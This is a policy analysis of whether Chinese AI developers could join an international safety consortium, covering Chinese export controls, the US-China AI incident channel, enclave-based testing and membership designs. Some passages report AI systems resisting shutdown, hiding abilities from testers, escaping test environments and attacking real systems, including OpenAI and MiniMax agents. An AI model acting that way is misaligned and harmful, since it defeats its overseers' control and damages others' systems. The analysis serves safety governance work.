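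An older channel is the World Internet Conference, which became an international organisation in 2022 and has its headquarters in Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent were among its founders. In November 2025 it published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. The report's contributors include employees of Sina Weibo, a social media company, and ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, as well as academics from Munich and Münster. Company staff can evidently write about safety with foreigners under a Chinese organisation's name, but neither Sina Weibo nor ZTE is a leading model developer, and the report is about policy.

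#### Framework 3.0 on cooperation

In September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's direction. The framework, which companies helped write, lists risks and countermeasures for developers and users. It is guidance, so it grants no permissions, but it indicates what kind of cooperation the CAC wants companies to pursue.

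Principle 1.4 calls for more exchange across disciplines and borders, and for countries to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for this work and refers to other, unnamed "authoritative, open" platforms. A safety consortium could claim to be one of these, but a closed group run by American companies would struggle to persuade a Chinese official that it was either authoritative or open.

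The previous version, from 2025, also endorsed cross-border cooperation. China Daily quoted an official of China's national cyber emergency centre as saying it would support joint work "under multilateral mechanisms". Version 3.0 adds a specific Chinese-led organisation for this cooperation.

Other passages are more useful to a consortium. The framework calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, and for international consensus on preventing agents from acting out of control. One text box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports and names no companies. So Chinese safety officials seem to learn about some of the most worrying incidents from public disclosures, and earlier, fuller warnings would be useful to them.

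But the framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore see a consortium's American members as a source of one safety risk even while working with them to reduce another.

### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments may soon exchange the kind of warning that companies have not. They held one formal meeting on AI risks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

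The first new session took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. MOFCOM announced it on 24 September and said it was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MOFCOM also licenses technology exports. If it comes to see safety exchanges as useful in the trade talks, it might look more favorably on a company that wants to join one. It could equally treat permission for such exchanges as something to bargain with.

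Before the two presidents met, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a system that American officials had proposed for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese foreign ministry at first declined to confirm it. When asked on 24 September whether China had agreed, a spokesperson told reporters to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

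Two days later, both governments had confirmed it. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses its preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

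US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government could use a planned incident channel to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models.

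A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no official statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger one. An AI agent that broke into a foreign hospital's computers would presumably qualify, but a new jailbreak that works on every chatbot might not.

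Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the summit that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or that the next round of dialogue, due in November, has taken place.

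Even a working channel would connect companies only through their governments. If Moonshot discovered that one of its agents had attacked a foreign system, it would tell Chinese officials, who would decide whether to tell American officials, who could then warn American developers. This avoids most of the legal problems Moonshot would face if it contacted American developers itself, but it is likely to be slower, and officials on either side might remove the technical details developers need.

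The channel weakens one argument against Chinese membership of a consortium, because Beijing has accepted in principle that some information about failures of Chinese models should reach the United States. However, it has not agreed to let companies decide what to send.

### The record by activity

Sorted by the seven activities a consortium might ask for, the public record looks like this:

| Activity | Closest public case | Does it go beyond published material? |
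|---|---|---|
| Attending meetings | Alibaba and Tencent at Bletchley Park; academics at IDAIS | Possibly, in conversation |
| Exchanging methods | Security standards by Ant Group and American companies | Not as far as is known |
| Sharing test results and incidents | DeepSeek's safety tests in *Nature*; the planned government channel | Reviewers saw drafts; the channel might carry unpublished warnings |
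| Giving testers API access | Access that any customer can buy | No |
| Handing over weights or training details | Open releases such as R1 and Kimi K3 | No |
| Lending staff | None known | – |
| Joining a foreign legal body | Baidu in the Partnership on AI; Alibaba in MLCommons | Membership did not require it |

Chinese participation is common in meetings, statements and published science, but rare or unknown in efforts that would require a company to share anything private with foreigners.

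This gap may exist because officials forbid such exchanges, or would if asked, but it could also have other causes. Companies don't announce confidential exchanges, and even the Frontier Model Forum describes what its members share only in general terms. A Chinese engineer may well have privately warned an American colleague about a flaw.

Chinese developers have had few chances to take part in private exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members and is not known to have invited any. The international network of safety institutes does not include China. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List. The listing restricts what American companies may export to Zhipu and would have complicated any closer work with the other Seoul signatories. The Chinese government is not known to have refused any Chinese developer's request to share private safety material with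 a foreign group.

The absence of Chinese developers from some efforts is therefore only modest evidence that China prohibits them from joining. The efforts they have joined are stronger evidence of what China permits, because they show that officials will tolerate company pledges, paid memberships and joint standards, at least when nothing secret is shared. But most of these cases date from before 2026.

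### Since the rules of 2026

Several kinds of participation have continued since Beijing tightened its rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered open releases within days of the October announcement. Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that MOFCOM published the draft controls while the governments were making progress on the AI dialogue. Neither side cancelled the talks in response. The ministries said the controls would leave room for normal international exchanges.

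No Chinese developer is known to have withdrawn from a safety pledge or an international safety project because of the new rules, or to have joined a new foreign-led one since. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments well before the travel approvals, the outbound investment order and the export draft. Fewer foreign invitations could explain the apparent lack of new participation as easily as Chinese restrictions such as travel approval could.

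The clearest growth in 2026 has been in government-run efforts, which are mostly based in China, apart from the talks with Washington. Between July and September, China gained a new international organisation in Shanghai, issued a safety framework that directs cooperation towards it, and agreed to an incident channel that Chinese officials will control. The registration duty was only seven weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to tell whether companies will keep cooperating outside these government channels.

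## Could a Chinese developer join? The argument premise by premise

Chinese companies have joined foreign safety efforts that asked for nothing secret. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that they couldn't join a consortium that did useful work:

1. A consortium worth joining needs its members to share things that China controls.
2. A Chinese developer needs the state's permission to share them.
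3. Officials would refuse permission, or attach conditions that the other members would reject.
4. No Chinese developer would join without permission.

It would follow that no Chinese developer could join a consortium worth joining.

The argument works only if "things that China controls" means the same things throughout. Officials might well stop a company from sending an unreleased model's weights to American competitors, but a consortium can evidently do without weights, since the Frontier Model Forum doesn't ask its members for them. A consortium does need test scores, but a Chinese company can usually send those without asking anyone. The sceptic has to find material that a consortium needs and that officials would refuse to release. The best candidate is probably details of unfixed flaws in AI agents, followed by methods for testing how well a model can hack.

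### Whether a consortium needs controlled material

Members of a consortium have to exchange something. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on American competition law, says that any valuable safety collaboration between leading developers will probably involve some sharing of information. Much of the value lies in what companies don't publish. A Chinese member that shared only its public papers would give the others nothing they couldn't already download.

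Rivals can share a good deal of safety research at low risk, however. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identified four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They then applied these risks to four areas of research. The last column of this table adds how Chinese rules would probably treat each area:

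| Area | Example | Main risk of working with a rival | Likely treatment in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used for training | Inspectors learn about the hardware, or a partner hides a backdoor in the method | Few limits if the partners publish the work |
| Protocols | A safety framework, or a shared definition of an AI incident | A government steers the standard to favour its own companies | Few limits |
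| Infrastructure | Shared test software or computers | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with the software | The October draft may restrict unpublished programs for testing agents |
| Evaluations | Joint tests, or methods for measuring dangerous abilities | Partners learn how to get more out of a model, or learn about hacking and weapons | Scores are mostly free to share, but the catalogue restricts methods for finding software flaws |

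Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the harder ones. They consider evaluations sensitive because a company that shares its best testing methods may also show competitors how to improve their products. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which testers use to find the most a model can do, but which also made models better at many tasks.

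Cold War rivals also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s, according to the same paper, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods may be shareable in the same way, but a method for training a trillion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests may not be, since it is hard to explain fully without describing how the developer trains its models.

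A sceptic can reply that the paper measures risks but not benefits, so it doesn't show that the easy areas would make a consortium worth joining. A shared definition of an incident is useful, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attack already under way. Most of what Frontier Model Forum members exchange, such as jailbreaks and reports of dangerous abilities, is closer to evaluations than to the easy areas.

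This reply is right about the value of such material, but much of it isn't subject to Chinese controls. A developer usually needs no licence to share a jailbreak with the user's details removed, or a report that a model can help with a dangerous task.

Developers in both countries also seem to think they have a good deal to discuss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May, lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum's director sat on its steering committee with four senior Chinese scientists. The report calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its companion report on AI agents draws on leading developers' practices, such as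 how they limit an agent's permissions or interrupt it. But both reports are public, and the meeting predates the October draft, so the reports are better evidence of shared interests than of what a Chinese company could say in private today.

Premise 1 is therefore probably true of a consortium that wants to examine its members' unreleased models closely or warn members about software flaws before a fix exists, but false of one that exchanges jailbreaks, test scores and safety frameworks. The second kind could still be worth joining.

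### Designs that keep controlled material in China

Organisers can also design a consortium so that members need to transfer less.

| Design | What leaves China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Material that anyone may read | Some warnings are too dangerous to publish |
| API access | A model's answers to testers | The developer sees the testers' questions |
| Tests inside China | Results only | Testers must trust the equipment, and the host can stop the test |
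| Tiered membership | Whatever each tier requires | Members in the outer tier receive less |

#### Publication

Chinese developers already share some safety work by publishing it. Zhipu and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and three Zhipu employees are among its contributors. American developers can read and comment on it without joining anything. The same is true of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has an adviser nominated by China.

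Publishing a warning can help a developer's competitors even when the material is safe for the public, because announcing a dangerous ability shows them that the ability is within reach. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyses this problem as a game between developers. In this game, developers with a valuable lead withhold true warnings more often because they have the most to lose if rivals chase them. Rivals chase less when developers can also report through a confidential channel that is rewarded as well as public warnings are.

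This is a reason to have a consortium rather than rely on journals and blog posts. But a channel that sends every warning straight to competitors wouldn't be confidential in the way that matters here. The consortium might need a small neutral office that receives the details and tells members only what they need to protect their own systems.

#### API access

The October draft leaves API access outside the export controls, so foreign testers could question an unreleased Chinese model on servers in China. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing through a developer's API shows the developer every question in plain text. The developer could then train its model to do well on those questions, deliberately or by accident. An American institute would also hesitate to send its best questions about biological weapons to a server in Hangzhou. API access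 therefore works best for questions that the testers don't mind revealing.

#### Tests inside China

Trask and colleagues describe a way for both sides to keep their secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The test goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave on a cloud service.
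2. The enclave produces a signed record of the software it is running, and both sides check that record.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, but only after both sides have approved the code.
5. The overall results go to the tester, and the enclave shuts down.

Their pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, on private questions from the AILuminate benchmark. A second test used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context. They estimated the computing overhead at less than 5 percent.

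Foreign testers could get a score from an enclave in China without the weights leaving the country. Moving the model to an enclave abroad would be simpler for the testers, but the October draft treats installing a restricted model on foreign servers as an export and doesn't seem to make an exception for encryption.

The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. A Chinese cloud provider and an American chipmaker would be unlikely to do that, so a test in China could in one respect be more trustworthy than a test elsewhere. But Google's pilot used an Nvidia H100, and US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. If the developer used Chinese chips, the cloud provider and the manufacturer would both answer to the Chinese government, and foreign testers would have much less reason to trust the result.

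Model size is another problem. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that such methods would need to become much more efficient to work for the most advanced models. The November pilot is progress, but its model was small enough for a machine with one H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a two-trillion-parameter model take up about 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 such chips.

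The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off. If the developer were the host, it or a Chinese official could block an embarrassing result, although neither could easily fake a good one. Testers would also want to know that the model in the enclave was the one customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm this without revealing the model. For now, testers could check roughly by comparing some answers from the model in the enclave with those of the public version.

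#### Tiered membership

A consortium could let companies join at different levels. Members of an inner tier might examine each other's unreleased models, and members of an outer tier might exchange warnings, jailbreaks and test scores. A Chinese developer could join the outer tier without applying for a licence to export its weights.

The drawback is that Chinese companies would be second-class members, which would probably confirm the suspicions of any official who already distrusted an American-run group. Organising the tiers by subject instead of by country might help. A member that reported jailbreaks but couldn't share unfixed software flaws, for example, would receive reports of jailbreaks but not of unfixed flaws. The same rule would apply to an American company that chose not to share flaws.

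### Permission for each item or for all of them

The case for premise 2 is that Chinese law gives officials many ways to control what leaves the country, including export licences, data assessments and rules on unpublished software flaws.

The premise is still too broad as a statement about the law, because companies can share published technology, benchmark scores and scrubbed jailbreaks without permission. But a cautious company may want to ask for permission anyway, and then it matters a good deal whether it has to ask every time or only once.

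Suppose that a consortium needs 12 transfers from its Chinese member in a year, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of approval. The chance that officials approve all 12 is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28, or about 28 percent.

If one standing approval covered all 12 transfers, and the chance of getting it was also 90 percent, the company would have a 90 percent chance of being able to make them all. To match that while asking each time, it would need about a 99.1 percent chance of approval for every item. An approval system that rarely refuses requests can therefore still make a member unreliable.

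The 90 percent is invented, and the example makes item-by-item permission look worse than it may be:

- Decisions aren't independent. Officials who have approved one jailbreak report will probably approve the next, and if they always followed their first decision, the chance for all 12 would return to 90 percent.
- A consortium may not need every item. On average officials would approve 10.8 of the 12, and the chance that they approve at least ten is about 89 percent.
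- Officials might be stricter about a standing approval, because they would be agreeing to transfers that they haven't seen. A refusal would also stop everything at once.

"One approval" may mean several, since MOFCOM, the CAC and MIIT control different material. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three would agree is about 73 percent.

No published Chinese rule seems to offer a single approval covering technology, data and software flaws, but some rules allow fairly broad approval for one of them. The CAC's security assessment can cover a continuing flow of data. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026 that MOFCOM's licences for dual-use goods can cover a single recipient or a wider group. The ordinary technology licence is less flexible because it depends on a particular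 contract.

A workable standing approval would probably list categories of material. Officials might allow test scores, safety frameworks and jailbreaks without user data, exclude weights and unfixed flaws, and name the companies that may receive the material. The developer's staff could then decide quickly whether a warning fitted the list, so officials would control the list but not each message.

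### What Beijing could gain or lose

Whether officials would agree is the hardest part of the argument to judge, because no Chinese developer is known to have asked.

Chinese officials have several reasons to refuse. One is that a consortium would let American companies learn the weaknesses of Chinese models. Former American officials interviewed by Chow recommended safety talks with China partly because the talks would show the United States how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. A Chinese security official who read this would have good reason to keep companies out of such exchanges.

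Beijing also prefers to discuss AI in bodies that it helps to lead or where governments speak for their countries. At the 2025 World Economic Forum, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about reckless competition between countries and offered to discuss rules under the United Nations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies AI risk, includes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and presents such statements as encouraging. They are, but they give more reason to hope for an agreement between states than for a Chinese company to join a private American association.

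The reasons for agreeing are also substantial. A Chinese member would hear about some serious incidents earlier and in more detail than the public, which should appeal to officials who worry about losing control of AI. It could also help write the tests that foreign regulators and customers may later apply to Chinese models. China already values this kind of influence in technical standards. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese participants promoted to their own advantage, but consider misuse of the process an exception.

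Xi Jinping has spoken in favour of cooperation several times in 2026. In July he called for open-source development and sharing, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Ma and Zhang 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). In September he told President Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's official account of their talks (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). An official who wants to approve a collaboration can quote these statements, but they don't oblige anyone to approve it. The remark about national security was probably aimed at American restrictions.

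A more specific sign came in November, after the draft controls. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Huawei, as well as from the University of Cambridge and the French safety organisation SaferAI. It proposes that countries and companies first exchange methods and test models jointly, and only later consider recognising each other's results. It also recommends sharing near misses, setting clear boundaries between confidential and public information, and exploring audits that protect privacy. These proposals are close to a plan for a modest safety consortium, but the report says it doesn't represent the position of any institution or country.

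Officials could satisfy many of these interests without letting a company join anything. The planned incident channel would give the government warnings from the United States, and Chinese scientists can already influence research priorities through international reports. Premise 3 is therefore plausible even if Beijing sincerely wants to cooperate on safety.

Officials may also prefer conditional approval to refusal. If they asked to review every report before the company sent it, the other members could probably accept the delay for research methods but not for urgent warnings. If they asked for copies of everything the company received, American members would probably reject the condition or stop sending anything sensitive. The duty to report software flaws to MIIT within two days already comes close to this condition. A consortium could avoid the problem by not exchanging information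 about unfixed flaws with Chinese members, but it would then lose some of the most useful warnings.

### Whether a company would join without permission

A company might decide it needs no permission, or ask officials informally and go ahead if it hears no objection. Zhipu may have done something like this when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

The same episode supports premise 4. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, reports that the people who drafted the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed at first. It cautions that the others may have held back for reasons other than a lack of interest, such as waiting for a signal from officials, disliking the terms or running out of time. Signing was also much less risky than sharing confidential findings would be today.

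Joining would put an executive at personal risk, since an export violation can lead to an exit ban under Order No. 841. The company would gain any business that membership brings, but its safety director may be barred from leaving the country if officials later object. The director therefore has good reason to wait for written approval, even if the company's lawyers think it unnecessary. Silence from officials would be poor protection, since they blocked the Manus sale months after the parties had completed it.

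The commercial case for taking the risk is limited because many foreign customers already seem willing to use Chinese models. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried American models for its investigation. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish between an attacker and a company defending itself, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead. A seat in a respected safety consortium might still reassure some customers, and foreign markets are important to Chinese developers. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer called the worldwide demand for cheap AI that customers can control a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for China, because few American companies supply it.

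Premise 4 is probably true for any regular exchange of confidential material, but less clearly true for pledges, public standards or a workshop. Companies may also differ on what counts as "permission". A trusted official's informal remark that the ministry has no objection might be enough for one company, while another would want a signed licence.

### Relying on a member whose government can intervene

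Even if a Chinese developer got permission, its government could later withdraw it. The other members would then have shared their warnings with a company that could no longer share its own, and they couldn't take that information back.

A consortium can limit this loss by exchanging material in small rounds, so that no member has ever given much more than the others. This works for information but less well for promises, such as an agreement to hold back models with a certain dangerous ability. If one member's government ordered it to release such a model, the others might feel they had to release theirs too.

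State interference with a company that remained a member might be worse than its withdrawal, because the other members might not notice. Officials could let harmless reports through and hold back the serious ones. But developers also have their own reasons to withhold serious reports. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* predicts that leading companies will hide some true warnings even with no government involved. Members therefore need a way to check for missing reports whichever country a company comes from, and testing each other's models through an API would be a start.

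American companies also answer to their government. The Commerce Department, for example, temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. American competition law also affects what companies can safely tell each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposes an exemption for AI safety, modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Until Congress passes such an exemption, what companies can safely share depends partly on how regulators interpret the existing rules.

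Some proposals would greatly increase the American government's control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies, in which American security agencies would oversee staff and computing clusters. It notes that security clearance can require people to get approval before travelling to scientific conferences abroad. An American researcher in such a project might face much the same limits as a Chinese researcher does now.

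American companies, however, can challenge their government in court and sometimes win. Even ByteDance, a Chinese company, benefited when American courts blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A Chinese developer has little chance of overturning an unwritten instruction. A consortium should therefore plan for interference by both governments, but expect less warning and explanation from China.

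### Three rival conclusions

People who accept most of these facts can still reach different conclusions about Chinese membership.

#### Membership is closed

On this view, a licence is formally possible but unlikely in practice. Beijing tightened its control over AI companies throughout 2026, from the Manus decision to the October draft. Officials also have a reason to refuse exchanges, since approving one that goes wrong could end their careers and refusing carries no risk for them. As models get better at hacking, more of what safety researchers want to share will also concern software flaws, where Chinese rules are among the strictest.

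No prominent author seems to argue outright that a Chinese developer could never join a safety consortium, but Alexander Yen, who researches Chinese foreign policy at Oxford, makes part of that case. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that China has begun to govern elite scientists and engineers as strategic assets. If he is right, officials will be reluctant to let them work closely with American competitors on any subject.

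MiniMax's latest release is newer evidence for this view. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the October draft, predicted that the first real signal of Chinese policy would be how companies released their next models. In December 2026 MiniMax presented M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the company left some abilities out of the public version and would provide them only to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". Foreign safety testers would have good reason to examine those abilities, but they apparently can't apply.

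However, the report doesn't say that officials ordered the restriction, and a company might reasonably start with institutions it knows. MiniMax also disclosed publicly that, in its tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, and combined software flaws to escape from a test environment and attack the company's own systems. These are the "capabilities of concern" that Frontier Model Forum members report to each other. MiniMax withheld the abilities but published a warning about them, which is mainly what a consortium needs.

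#### Membership is open by permission

On this view, Chinese officials want the power to refuse foreign collaborations but don't intend to refuse all of them. The October draft left API access and open releases largely unrestricted, and the first companies reportedly registered such releases within days. Officials might also allow a narrow exchange if the developer proposing it clearly listed what it would share.

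Schaefer is the named person who comes closest to holding this view, although she was discussing model exports, not consortium membership. She told the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing has to balance the competitiveness of its models against security and control, and that it usually looks for a compromise when such interests conflict. She guessed that foreigners might get online access to a new model immediately but have to wait for the weights until officials had reviewed them. The October draft similarly separated API access from the transfer of weights, which is some evidence that she understands how the regulators think.

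*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, and that bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums would be an important first step. Every country gains if other countries' systems are safer, so each has an incentive to share solutions.

This view's best examples are open releases, which Beijing wanted for commercial reasons, so they are weak evidence that it would allow private exchanges with competitors. The view also risks becoming impossible to disprove, since after every refusal its supporters can say the company should have asked for something narrower. The view would be more informative if they named an exchange they expected officials to approve, such as regular reports of jailbreaks with no user data.

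#### Only state-backed institutes can take part

On the third view, China will take part in confidential safety work, but through institutes the state trusts. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no companies among its members, could be the channel. An institute can ask several ministries for approval more easily than a start-up can. It can also collect findings from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot and remove what shouldn't leave the country, so that no single executive has to take the risk. Foreign governments also organise much of their own testing through institutes.

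Few people firmly predict this, but analysts of the association have discussed related questions. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) linked the association's launch to China's increasingly concrete discussion of catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the association "potentially a kernel of important things to come", but asked whether it showed a serious national commitment or was mostly talk.

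Taken literally, "only" is too strong, because employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax have contributed to international safety reports in 2026, and companies have signed pledges and written standards in their own names. If the claim is limited to confidential exchanges, it is consistent with the record but unconfirmed, since no Chinese institute is publicly known to have passed a developer's private findings to foreigners.

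The arrangement would also limit what a consortium could do, because the institutes don't control the leading models and so couldn't fix a flaw or promise to delay a release. A warning sent to a state-backed institute would be closer to the Chinese government than one sent to a company. An American developer that feared its warnings would reach Chinese intelligence agencies would therefore find this arrangement worse, even though Chinese officials would find it much easier to approve.
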